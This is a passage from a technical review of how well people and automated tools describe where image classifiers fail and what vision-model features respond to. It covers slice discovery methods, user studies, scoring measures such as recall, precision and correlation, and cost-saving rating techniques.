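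The purses below the threshold may be quite different from the purses without buckles. In a class of 1,300 images, about 615 fall below the threshold. Suppose that 400 of these and 200 of the 685 above it have no visible buckle, and that on each side of the threshold the classifier does equally well with and without a buckle. These assumptions are invented, but the first two rows of the table follow from Barlow's published results.

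| Purses | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 615 | 257 | 42% |
| At or above the threshold | 685 | 144 | 21% |
| Without a buckle (invented) | 600 | 209 | 35% |
| With a buckle (invented) | 700 | 192 | 27% |

The difference in error rate shrinks from 21 percentage points to between 7 and 8. An engineer who collected photographs of purses without buckles would be working on a much weaker pattern than the one Barlow reported. But if missing buckles cause the errors, purses without them might have an error rate above 42%. The only way to find out is to collect images that fit the description and count the errors.

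### Testing 180 descriptions

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether participants' descriptions of slices identified real failures. They name Barlow's practitioner study as one of the closest to their own and note that it did not check whether participants were right.

They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise which of 91 kinds of object appear in everyday photographs, and planted no faults in it. They chose five classes from the test photographs: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Every photograph in a class contains that object, so an error means that the model missed it.

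Two slice discovery algorithms then searched each class for coherent groups with many errors. Domino groups images by their CLIP representations, true labels and model predictions, and returns the groups in which labels and predictions differ most. PlaneSpot uses the last hidden layer of the model under study and the model's confidence, and ranks groups by error rate times number of errors. Within a class, this ranking matches the one given by Barlow's importance value. As a baseline, the researchers made slices by drawing missed images at random. The two algorithms and the baseline each supplied four slices per class, 60 in total.

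The participants were 15 computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or computer vision, or had worked in the field. Each described 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, for a total of 180 descriptions. Three participants saw each slice.

For each class, participants first saw 40 random photographs and the model's overall accuracy. They then saw 20 images from each slice, with red borders around those in which the model had missed the object. They wrote a hypothesis (a description of a group of images on which the model does worse), marked the images that fit it, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Participants were instructed to give a single concept that fit as many of the images as possible. In a pilot study without this rule, people had written hypotheses like "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal".

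To test a hypothesis, the researchers had CLIP rank the photographs in the class by their similarity to the participant's words. They looked through up to 80 of the top-ranked photographs and kept the first 40 that fit, using a written guide to decide. For "people feeding a giraffe", for example, a person had to be in the picture, and either the person or the giraffe had to be holding food. While labelling, the researchers did not know which method had produced the slice or how often the model had been wrong on the images.

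They then calculated the performance gap,

$$\mathrm{Gap}=\mathrm{accuracy}(\hat D)-\mathrm{accuracy}(\hat\Phi),$$

where $\hat\Phi$ is the sample of photographs that fit the hypothesis, and $\hat D$ is the 100 photographs in the class that CLIP finds most similar to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". They called a hypothesis correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points.

For one slice, all three participants wrote that the model does worse on broccoli on pizza. The model detects broccoli in 88% of the comparison photographs. If it detected broccoli in 24 of 40 photographs of broccoli on pizza (an invented figure), its accuracy there would be 60%, a gap of 28 points, and the hypothesis would count as correct. If it detected broccoli in 30 of the 40, the gap would be only 13 points, and the hypothesis would count as incorrect even though the model would still do somewhat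 worse on pizza.

The choice of comparison matters because the model finds broccoli in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs, so an accuracy of 60% on pizza would look slightly better than average. Johnson and colleagues think CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views first, and these are easy for the model. They tried to cancel out this preference by letting CLIP choose both samples.

### About half were correct

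For 136 of the 180 hypotheses, the researchers found at least 15 matching photographs, the minimum they required. Of these, 70 (51%) were correct.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Images that fit, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. This held for thresholds from 10 to 40 points, except that PlaneSpot also narrowly beat random errors at 30 points. Slice discovery can therefore help, but people shown random errors were already right about a third of the time.

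Participants found slices from both PlaneSpot and Domino easier to describe than random errors, with no significant difference between the two algorithms. Yet about half of the checkable hypotheses about PlaneSpot's slices were false. This is a reason for caution about Barlow's crowd study, which relied on ratings of ease and confidence.

Coherence was no better as a guide. For hypotheses about Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the rank correlation between the number of images that fit and the performance gap was only 0.08. When at least 15 of the 20 images fit, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for these two algorithms overall. With about 85 hypotheses, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.13 to 0.29, which is compatible with a modest link, but one too weak for an engineer to rely on.

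Participants also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three gave equivalent hypotheses for only 10 of the 40 slices from the two algorithms (25%), and for 12 slices all three differed. A pair of hypotheses counted as equivalent if either of two annotators considered it equivalent. This rule was lenient, since the annotators disagreed on 22 of the 48 pairs that counted. However, some judgments were strict, and "a photo of children eating broccoli" and "photos of broccoli and small children" counted as different. Two different hypotheses can also both be correct, so disagreement does not prove that anyone was wrong. But the images a team collects may depend on which engineer looks at the slice.

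### Why a coherent slice can mislead

A slice discovery algorithm searches for errors, so it may select only the failures from a group of images that the model mostly gets right. The table shows two invented slices from a class in which the model detects 85% of the giraffes.

| Hypothesis | Images that fit, out of 20 | Accuracy on the slice | Accuracy on all photographs that fit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
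| Giraffes with zebras | 20 | 20% | 85% (170 of 200) | 0 points |
| Giraffes in silhouette | 12 | 30% | 40% (20 of 50) | 45 points |

The zebra slice is perfectly coherent, and the model missed the giraffe in 16 of its 20 images. But the model missed only 30 of the 200 giraffes photographed with zebras, which is the same 15% rate as for the whole class. The slice's failure rate is high because the algorithm put more than half of those 30 failures into it and left out nearly all the successes. The silhouette slice looks less coherent but leads to a correct hypothesis.

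Domino's formula shows how this can happen. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, adapt the algorithm to chest X-rays and give the quantity it maximises as

$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(u_i\mid S_j)\,\big[P(y_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the numerical representation of image $i$, $y_i$ is its true label, $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction, and $S_j$ is a group. The term $P(u_i\mid S_j)$ favours groups of similar images. The bracket favours groups whose images share a label and a prediction, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the bracket. Johnson and colleagues used the default, $\gamma = 10$.

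If all 200 zebra photographs are in one group, the chance of a "missed" prediction is 0.15. That chance raised to the tenth power is about 6 in a billion. In a group that contains only missed giraffes, the same term is 1. The fit therefore improves greatly if the algorithm separates the missed giraffes from the others, even when the photographs look alike.

Johnson and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it directly. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues describe the same risk in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022). They write that new images matching an error cluster's caption should also have a high failure rate, but warn that automatic clusters can overfit to a few errors, especially in small test sets. Based on Johnson and colleagues' work, *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats discovered slices as a source of hypotheses and tests each hypothesis on a slice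 meant to contain every relevant example.

People's choice of words may also weaken the link between coherence and correctness. A broad description such as "giraffes outdoors" could fit all 20 images in a slice, but it would also fit most of the class, so its gap would be close to zero. Participants had to find a description that fit as many images as possible, which may have pushed them towards broad descriptions.

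### How firm are the figures?

The researchers could not check 44 of the 180 hypotheses because they found too few matching photographs. The share of correct hypotheses could therefore be anywhere from 39%, if all 44 were false, to 63%, if all were true. Domino would still lead the baseline by about 52% to 45% even if all its unchecked hypotheses were false and all the baseline's were true. This comparison uses the appendix's counts of checked hypotheses, 43 of 60 for Domino and 51 of 60 for the baseline, although the appendix's counts add up to 138 overall instead of 136.

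The overall rate depends more on how the researchers searched for photographs. They repeated the analysis with two other methods, both of which compared matching photographs with the whole class. One kept the original matching photographs, and the other used CLIP to find photographs that fit the hypothesis better than they fit the plain class name.

| Method of checking | All | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
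|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both samples chosen by CLIP | 51% | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Same matching photographs, whole class | 37% | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Changed search, whole class | 68% | 89% | 67% | 48% |

Comparing CLIP's easy photographs with the whole class tends to hide failures, which probably explains the 37%. The changed search tends to exaggerate them, because the photographs it found were harder, but it found more that fit, so 160 hypotheses could be checked. In a small trial with five hypotheses, the model's accuracy on matching photographs was 30% with the changed search and 47% with the original one. The main method is a reasonable compromise, but "about half" is only a rough rate. The order of the three sources stayed the same each time, and coherence never predicted correctness.

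Small samples add uncertainty. If the model's true accuracy on a group is 60%, an estimate from 15 photographs has a standard error of about 13 points, and one from 40 photographs about 8. Some hypotheses near the 20-point threshold must therefore have been misclassified. The significance tests also treat the hypotheses as independent, although three people described each slice and each method supplied only 20 slices. This probably makes Domino's advantage look more certain than it is.

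The matching photographs also came from the test photographs that the algorithms had searched, and Johnson and colleagues do not say that they removed the 20 on display. A sample of 40 could therefore include up to 20 images that an algorithm had picked partly because the model failed on them. Including them would make some false hypotheses look correct.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, examine this problem in tests of language models. A pattern tends to look stronger than it is when the same data are used both to choose it and to measure its strength. They therefore choose patterns on one half of the examples and check them on the other. In one experiment, they shuffled the errors at random so that none of 41 candidate properties had any real connection to failure. Their procedure still selected at least one property in 23% of runs, and at least one passed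 the check on the other half in 8.5% of runs.

A hypothesis that fails such a check may still be true. In simulations with about 150 examples, the same procedure confirmed a real 15-point difference in less than 10% of runs. A small gap is therefore inconclusive for an engineer with 20 matching photographs.

The participants were students, and they spent only about two and a half to five minutes on each slice. People who know their data well might form better hypotheses. But the photographs showed everyday objects, so the task required little specialist knowledge, and the participants had similar training to the developers these tools are meant for.

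### What carries over to Barlow

Barlow's clusters are less prone to the problem in the zebra example, because every image in the class falls on one side of the threshold or the other. A single threshold can't separate the missed giraffes from other photographs with the same activation. Barlow's reported error rate is therefore the true rate for the whole cluster, at least in the data it searched.

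The weak step is describing the cluster in words. Johnson and colleagues' participants saw the failures themselves, marked with red borders. Barlow's users have to infer what the failures lack from images that are usually outside the cluster. This leaves more room for error, but it is a different task, so the 51% can't be used to estimate how often Barlow's users are right.

The 20-point threshold is also too strict for Barlow's rules. The purse cluster's error rate is only 11 points above its class's, so "no buckle" would count as incorrect even if it described the cluster perfectly. Barlow's own 10-point margin would be fairer.

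The findings about coherence and disagreement are more relevant. Six pictures that all show a buckle are good evidence for the name "buckle", but they are not evidence of how the classifier performs on purses without one. Two practitioners may also describe the same feature differently, as Barlow's crowd workers often did.

Checking a Barlow description would take extra care because most of its rules concern something missing. Johnson and colleagues note that CLIP treats a phrase much like an unordered collection of words, so a search for "a purse without a buckle" might return mostly purses with buckles. Drawing purses at random and having someone who doesn't know the classifier's answers mark whether each has a buckle would be safer. If the error rates were 42% and 21%, 100 purses of each kind would show a difference of more than three standard errors. Singla and colleagues' participants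 could have done this for at least one feature in an afternoon.

### Tools that start from the words

One way to close the gap is to write the description first, then find the images. Gao and colleagues built AdaVision, a tool that takes a description typed by the user, such as "stop sign", and retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The user marks some of the model's answers as right or wrong, and the tool searches for more pictures like the failures. It also suggests new descriptions to try.

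Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field tested AdaVision on image classification, object detection and captioning. They found nearly twice as many failures with it as with a plain text search, and the groups they found had failure rates two to three times as high as those of the groups Domino found. However, AdaVision steers its search towards failures, and participants moved on once they had found eight to ten in a group. The failures they collected therefore show that a problem exists, but not how often the model fails across all the images that fit the description.

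The researchers also retrained a classifier on the failures that users had found, and its accuracy on unseen images from those groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. This supports the users' groups, because a group of unrelated mistakes would be unlikely to produce such an improvement.

*HiBug2* also chooses descriptions before forming slices, but a language model supplies the descriptions. It gives every image tags such as "indoor" or "partially occluded", then looks for combinations of tags on which the classifier has low accuracy. The error rate is therefore measured on the images with those tags, which avoids the mismatch in the buckle example as long as the tags are correct. The paper contrasts this with older methods, which cluster errors first and describe them afterwards, and have produced descriptions like "a photo of setup by banana". Like Barlow's, its user study did not test whether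 people learned anything true about the classifier.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to automating Johnson and colleagues' check. A language model proposes hypotheses about where an object detector fails, and a second model scores how well each object fits the description, from 0 to 1. The tool accepts a hypothesis only if errors become more common as the score rises. It accepted "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected "very distant cars" because errors showed no consistent trend with the score. It left a hypothesis about cars hidden by trees undecided because there were too few examples.

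This test uses successes as well as failures, so it could expose the zebra slice. But it slides a window along the sorted scores and keeps the steepest slope it finds, which gives a false hypothesis several chances to pass. A version based on rank correlation, with a correction for testing many hypotheses, performed about equally well. To evaluate the accepted hypotheses, Zhang and colleagues had the language model that proposed them compare them with 21 failure patterns defined by three vision researchers. The model judged 74% of the hypotheses relevant to a known pattern. This evaluation did not test what a person would conclude from reading the hypotheses.

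### Automatic descriptions of finished slices

Other recent tools still form the slices first and have software describe them. Some also reward coherence directly. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, give each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\,l_i+\lambda\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij},$$

with a limit on the total weight. Here $l_i$ is the model's loss on image $i$, $q_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of image $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of coherence. Given two photographs with equally many neighbours in the slice, the formula prefers the one that the model got wrong. It contains no penalty for leaving out similar photographs that the model got right. Yu and colleagues nonetheless put more emphasis on coherence than on the model's performance when they compare methods,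 which is the practice that Johnson and colleagues had warned against.

Konforti and colleagues go further and build their slices only from misclassified images. They rank the slices by how compact they are and how consistently the model gives the same wrong answer. Their keywords come from the classifier's own concepts, but a slice containing only errors can't show how the classifier does on similar images. Someone who reads "dark skin" beside a slice would still need to check the error rate for all images with dark skin. The researchers evaluated their method on benchmarks with known biases.

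Six practitioners from the driver-assistance industry tested *VISLIX* (2025), a tool in which GPT describes slices of an object detector's errors. They rated its explanations and could also test their own ideas. One wondered whether snow caused the detector to miss cars, so he searched for cars in snow and adjusted a slider until the slice contained five false detections and eight missed cars. The detector found 27% of the cars in this slice, compared with 78% overall.

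This seems to confirm the idea, but the percentages imply that the slice contained only about 11 real cars and that the detector found three of them. The search also covers only written explanations of individual errors, so it leaves out snowy photographs in which the detector made no mistakes. As in the zebra example, the practitioner could have gathered the failures in snow without learning how common they are.

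The practitioners in this study rated some of the explanations poorly. One explanation was that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but the researchers thought it more likely that these objects had hidden part of the dog. Collecting pictures of empty sofas would help with mistaken objects but not with hidden dogs. Other descriptions were more useful. When the researchers retrained a person detector on images that matched the descriptions of eight slices, its average precision rose from 75.4% to 78.5%, while extra training on the original data lowered it to 72.7%. They did not try retraining on images that matched descriptions of randomly chosen slices, so the gain may not depend on whether the descriptions identified the failures correctly.

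Liu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing each slice of failures with correctly classified X-rays of the same class. Their tool lists the words that are more common in the reports on the failures. They planted three kinds of fault, so they knew which words to expect. "Lateral" appeared, as expected, when the classifier had seen too few side views. When the fault was in the labels of frontal views, the most distinctive word was "portable". This clue is correct, because portable machines usually take frontal X-rays, but a reader who didn't know that might think the portable machines caused the failures. The study included no human readers, so it can't show how many would have understood the clue.

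## How should a description of a feature be scored?

Neither of the Barlow studies compared people's descriptions with the features' activations, so anyone who repeats them has to decide how to score the descriptions. A researcher can use the describer's confidence, measure agreement with other people's descriptions, or check the description against the images that activate the feature most or against images from the whole dataset. The most demanding test is whether someone who has only the description can predict the feature's activation on new images.

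Asking people how confident they are takes almost no effort, but Johnson and colleagues found that pictures can be easy to describe and still lead to a false description. Confidence is still worth recording because engineers will act on the descriptions they feel sure of. A study that also uses a better scoring method can test whether the confident descriptions are the accurate ones.

Agreement is harder to measure. Barlow's crowd study compared averaged word vectors, while *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* used BERTScore, which compares words in the context of their sentences. The main weakness is that people who have all seen the same few pictures can agree on the same mistake, and a better comparison of words does not fix this. Disagreement isn't a reliable sign of error either, since annotators in the bird study gave different names to much the same heatmaps.

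### Checking only the most activating images

For a long time, the usual test was to show raters a description next to the images that activate the feature most. In a crowd study added to *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), three raters per feature saw the ten most activating images and rated on a five-point scale whether the description matched them. The plausibility score in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* uses CLIP to make a similar comparison with crops from the top nine images.

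Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that this kind of test measures only recall. Let $a_i$ be 1 if image $i$ strongly activates the feature and 0 if not, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the description fits the image and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sum_i a_i},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

Recall is the share of activating images that the description fits. Precision is the share of fitting images that activate the feature. Raters who see only activating images can't tell when a description is too broad, because they never see images that fit the description but don't activate the feature.

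Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images activate a feature, and all 100 show dogs. "Dog" then has a recall of 100%. But if 1,200 of the 10,000 images show dogs, its precision is only 100/1,200, or 8%. Correlation takes both kinds of mistake into account. When both quantities are yes or no, it is

$$r=\frac{p_{ac}-p_a p_c}{\sqrt{p_a(1-p_a)\,p_c(1-p_c)}},$$

where $p_a$ is the share of images that activate the feature, $p_c$ the share that fit the description, and $p_{ac}$ the share that do both. For "dog", this gives $(0.01-0.0012)/0.0323$, or 0.27. The table compares it with three other descriptions, using invented counts.

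| Description | Images that fit | Of these, activating | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 4,000 | 100 | 100% | 2.5% | 0.12 |
| Dog | 1,200 | 100 | 100% | 8.3% | 0.27 |
| Dog's face in close-up | 110 | 90 | 90% | 82% | 0.86 |
| Pug | 20 | 20 | 20% | 100% | 0.45 |

Raters who see only the top images would prefer the overly broad "animal" to "dog's face in close-up", although the close-up description predicts by far the best what activates the feature. Scoring by precision alone would instead rank the overly narrow "pug" first.

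### Which measures notice a bad description?

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests and applied them to 18 measures. They began with the correct labels for a concept, which mark every image or piece of text that contains it. In one test, they deleted about half of these labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the other, they roughly doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often some of the measures did so, averaged over neurons from several vision and language models.

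| Measure | Score fell with half the labels | Score fell with twice the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen activating image ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one. Oikarinen and colleagues class the forced-choice tests of Zimmermann and colleagues as closely related to AUC. The mean activation difference is the average activation on images that fit the description minus the average on those that don't. Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests, including correlation and intersection over union, which La Rosa and colleagues used.

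Random changes to labels are a crude model of human error, because a person who describes a feature too broadly names a broader category, such as "dog", instead of adding random images. The researchers therefore repeated the second test with real broader categories and got nearly the same results. They also compared the measures on neurons with known meanings, such as those in a classifier's last layer, which each represent one class. Correlation was the best at scoring correct descriptions higher than incorrect ones.

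The last row of the table matters because many studies calculate correlation on a sample that is half top activators and half random images. In the dog example, a sample of 25 top images and 25 random ones would contain about 28 dogs, including all 25 top images. The correlation for "dog" would rise from 0.27 to about 0.89. "Dog's face in close-up" would score about 0.90, so nearly all of the difference between a poor description and a good one would disappear.

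### Making a full check affordable

To score a description against all images, someone has to judge whether it fits each of them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, put the cost at about $600 for one description and the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They used the correlation between the description's fit and the feature's actual activation, which need not be 0 or 1:

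$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\sigma_c}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations, and $N$ is the number of images.

Drawing a small random sample doesn't work well, because most concepts are rare. If 1% of images show a buckle, a sample of 180 will contain about two. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. Ideally, an image's chance of selection would be proportional to the size of its term in the sum. That requires knowing $c_i$ in advance, so they used a guess from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image:

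$$q(x_i)=0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x_i)+0.2\,p(x_i)$$

The uniform distribution $p$ gives every image some chance of selection. Each sampled term then gets the weight $p/q$, so an image five times as likely to appear as under uniform sampling counts one-fifth as much. Because of this weighting, a poor prediction from SigLIP makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Sampling this way reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

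The other problem is that raters make mistakes. The Mechanical Turk workers were wrong about 23% of the time, which is disastrous for rare concepts. If 100 of 10,000 images show a buckle, a worker with that error rate would correctly mark 77 of them but also mark 2,277 images without one. The researchers collected several ratings per image and used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the concept is present:

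$$c_i=\frac{P(R_i\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(R_i\mid C)\,P(C)+P(R_i\mid \text{not }C)\,P(\text{not }C)}$$

$R_i$ is the set of ratings for image $i$, and $P(C)$ is the prior, the probability of the concept before anyone has rated the image. With a prior of 5%, three "yes" ratings out of three raise the probability to 66%, but two out of three raise it only to 15%. A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in both cases. The prior can also come from SigLIP. If that prior is 50%, two "yes" ratings out of three raise the probability to 77%.

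Pooling ratings in this way cut the number needed per image to about a third. Together, the two techniques reduced the estimated cost of scoring 1,000 descriptions from about $90,000 to $2,160, or $2.16 per description for 180 images and three raters. The scores are still approximate. With this number of ratings, *Beyond Top Activations* found an average error in the estimated correlation of around 20% using SigLIP's prior and around 25% using the fixed prior, in a test on ten neurons with known labels.

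Better raters might help as much as better statistics. Three of the researchers rated images for the same ten neurons as the crowd workers in that test, and they agreed with one another more. Their Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is none), was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for the crowd workers. In the main study, kappa was 0.19 for one network and 0.27 for the other.

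### How machine-written descriptions ranked

The main study scored descriptions from five automatic methods for 100 neurons in each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The table shows the average correlation for the two networks. The first column uses the fixed 5% prior, so only human ratings determine whether a description fits, and the second uses SigLIP's prior. The first column averages the published results for each network.

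| Method | Human ratings only | Ratings with SigLIP's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| DnD | 0.085 | 0.104 |
| INVERT | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | 0.072 | 0.112 |

DnD (from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*) and MAIA both use large language models to write free descriptions, yet they did no better than methods that pick a concept from a fixed list. The researchers think this is because both focus on the images that activate a feature most and so write descriptions that are too specific. MAIA also sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity" instead of a description.

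Linear Explanations came first in both columns, but its lead is less secure than the second column suggests. It was the only method designed to explain the whole range of activations, which the correlation measures. The version in the study also uses SigLIP to choose its concepts, so a prior from SigLIP may favour it. With human ratings alone, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either network. Oikarinen and Weng had developed both methods.

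All the scores are low. The ResNet-50 neurons come from the same position in the network as Barlow's features, although *Beyond Top Activations* does not describe the network as a robust model. One neuron responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept could predict it well. A practitioner who scored 0.2 on such a feature might have done as well as anyone could. When the researchers used SigLIP instead of people to score the descriptions, Linear Explanations' correlation for the ResNet-50 rose from 0.24 to 0.38 once it could combine several weighted concepts. La Rosa and colleagues' five-range descriptions reached 0.15 on the same test, despite using up to 15 concepts.

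The study did not include descriptions written by people, so it can't show where a practitioner would have ranked.

### Predicting activations from the words alone

In simulation scoring, one person or model looks at some images and writes a description of the feature. A simulator, given only this description, then predicts how strongly the feature will respond to new images. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the actual activations. The method comes from research on language models, where *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still uses it with predictions from 0 to 10. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the early research, notes that larger models were better simulators but had not yet matched humans.

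A simulator that predicts a feature's activations from its description does nearly what an engineer has to do with a Barlow rule. An engineer who reads "buckle" must decide which purses will activate the feature strongly and which weakly. The simulator also has to predict when the feature stays inactive, which people rating the top images never consider.

A low score may come from the simulator rather than the description, though. When Chiaburu and colleagues used different versions of the Gemma language model to describe and simulate features from one sparse autoencoder, the average score ranged from 0.20 to 0.35. A simulator can also get a reasonable score without using the description, for instance by predicting which kinds of image usually activate features. A simple control is to give the simulator the wrong description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) does this for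 language models, giving a simulator each text once with the feature's own explanation and once with a shuffled one. Chiaburu and colleagues instead shuffled the captions that stood in for the images, and the average score dropped from 0.35 to about zero.

People can predict a feature's responses well when its description is good. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read machine-written descriptions of text features and judged whether each feature would respond to a given passage. Their averaged answers correlated at 0.81 with the features' actual responses and were right for 27 of 30 passages. All three errors were missed responses. But engineers usually work with ordinary features and one person's judgement. The study drew its 30 features from the 60 with the highest automatic interpretability scores, and averaging five people's answers removes much of the individual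 error.

### Sixteen people and a language model

Chiaburu and colleagues directly compared people with Gemma at both describing and simulating vision features, which few studies have done. Gemma outscored the average participant by 0.66 to 0.51 on the branches feature and by 0.88 to 0.63 on the water feature.

The features came from a sparse autoencoder trained on bird photographs. For each feature, participants saw five highly activating images, each divided into 16 squares with an activation of 0, 1 or 2 printed on every square. After describing the feature, they filled in the activations for the squares of ten new images, five top-activating and five random. Gemma had captions of the squares instead of the images, and wrote its descriptions using activations on a finer scale from 0 to 10.

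The people had the advantage of seeing the images. They also simulated from their own descriptions, so they could use anything they remembered from the examples, even if they had not written it down. Their scores therefore measure how well they understood the feature rather than how useful their descriptions would be to someone else. The researchers also removed five of the original 21 participants because their descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "an object part". If those five had all scored zero, the averages would have been 0.39 and 0.48.

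Gemma still did better than the average participant on both features, and by more than the variation between people can explain. But the study can't show whether it would do better on other features. If Gemma and the average person were equally likely to do better on any given feature, Gemma would still do better on both a quarter of the time. The researchers had also picked two of the features with the highest activations. Most participants could easily name them, and neither resembles sky and wires.

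More participants would have given a more exact average for branches and water, but only testing more features would show how well people describe features in general. The researchers limited the study to two features because these alone took participants an average of 25 minutes.

People tended to predict well on the same images as Gemma. The correlation between their scores across images was 0.62, but it is based on 14 images, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. This is encouraging evidence for replacing human simulators with a model, but far from enough to justify it.

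### Automatic measures that disagree

Researchers often skip descriptions and calculate from the network whether a feature should be interpretable. Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven measures across their 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset. Two were Gemma's simulation score and the monosemanticity score, which is the average similarity of pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature. The other five describe the autoencoder, such as how accurately it reconstructs activations and how many of its features are active at once.

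Only three pairs of measures had correlations stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign to what the researchers expected. The simulation score did not correlate strongly with any other measure, including the monosemanticity score. In a separate comparison within one network, the original units scored higher than the autoencoder features on monosemanticity but lower on simulation, so which kind of feature looks easier to interpret depends on the measure.

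The measures may disagree because images can look alike overall while the feature responds to a detail that nobody mentions, and very different images can share something easy to name. But the 27 combinations use only three kinds of autoencoder. The captions also limit the simulation score, so a study with better captions might find that the measures are more closely related.

Human data also suggest caution about late layers. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) ran software on Zimmermann and colleagues' forced-choice tests. The software picked the new image most similar to any of the reference images. This predicted people's choices fairly well in the early layers of a ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71, but less well in later ones. Barlow takes its features from the end of the network, where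 image similarity is a poorer substitute for human judgment.

### Experts who could run experiments

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) compared machine descriptions of neurons with experts' descriptions. Its system, MAIA, uses the language model GPT-4V to investigate a neuron. MAIA looks at the 15 images that activate the neuron most, generates or edits pictures to test its ideas, and revises its description. Eight interpretability researchers used the same tools on a quarter of the neurons, with one researcher per neuron. They typically ran seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and up to 39 for difficult ones.

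To score each description, another language model used it to write prompts for an image generator. If the description is right, some of the generated images should activate the neuron and the others should not. The table shows the neuron's average activation on the images that should activate it minus its average on the others. MILAN, an older method, describes a neuron from the images that activate it most, without running experiments. The DINO figures are recalculated from the results for each layer because the published averages do not match those results.

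| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.57 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| DINO | 1.35 | 2.16 | 3.30 |
| CLIP | 1.05 | 1.66 | 1.40 |

The experts did better than MAIA on two networks and slightly worse on the third. But their averages cover only about 25 neurons per network, while MAIA's cover 100, so some of the difference may come from the choice of neurons. The score is also similar to the mean activation difference, which often failed to penalise descriptions that are too narrow. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA can write such descriptions. In one case, it generated an underwater picture with a higher activation than any real photograph, stopped experimenting, and wrote a description that fitted only that picture. MAIA's descriptions also had a low correlation in *Beyond Top Activations*, which suggests the same problem, although that study used a newer language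 model. Nobody has scored the experts' descriptions by correlation, so they might be too narrow as well.

The researchers avoided generated pictures in a second comparison by building artificial neurons from an object detector. Some of these neurons respond to one thing, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two things, or to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Crowd workers saw a neuron's correct label and two descriptions, and chose the description that better matched the label. They preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time and MAIA's descriptions to the experts' 53% of the time.

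Unlike most studies of descriptions, this comparison has known correct answers, but the neurons detect only simple things that software can outline. It also used GPT-4V, which is several generations behind current models, so machine descriptions have probably improved. Other comparisons are even weaker. *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models* (2023) reports high agreement with human annotations but supports this with examples, such as a unit that both the method and the annotators described as responding to clothing.

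### A scoring plan for the practitioner study

A repeat of the Microsoft study would need many more features, chosen at random from those that Barlow selects. Forty features, each described by three practitioners, would give 120 descriptions. The feature should be the unit of analysis, since three descriptions of the same feature are not independent. A few fake features, made from random images and unrelated heatmaps, would provide the control that the crowd study lacked.

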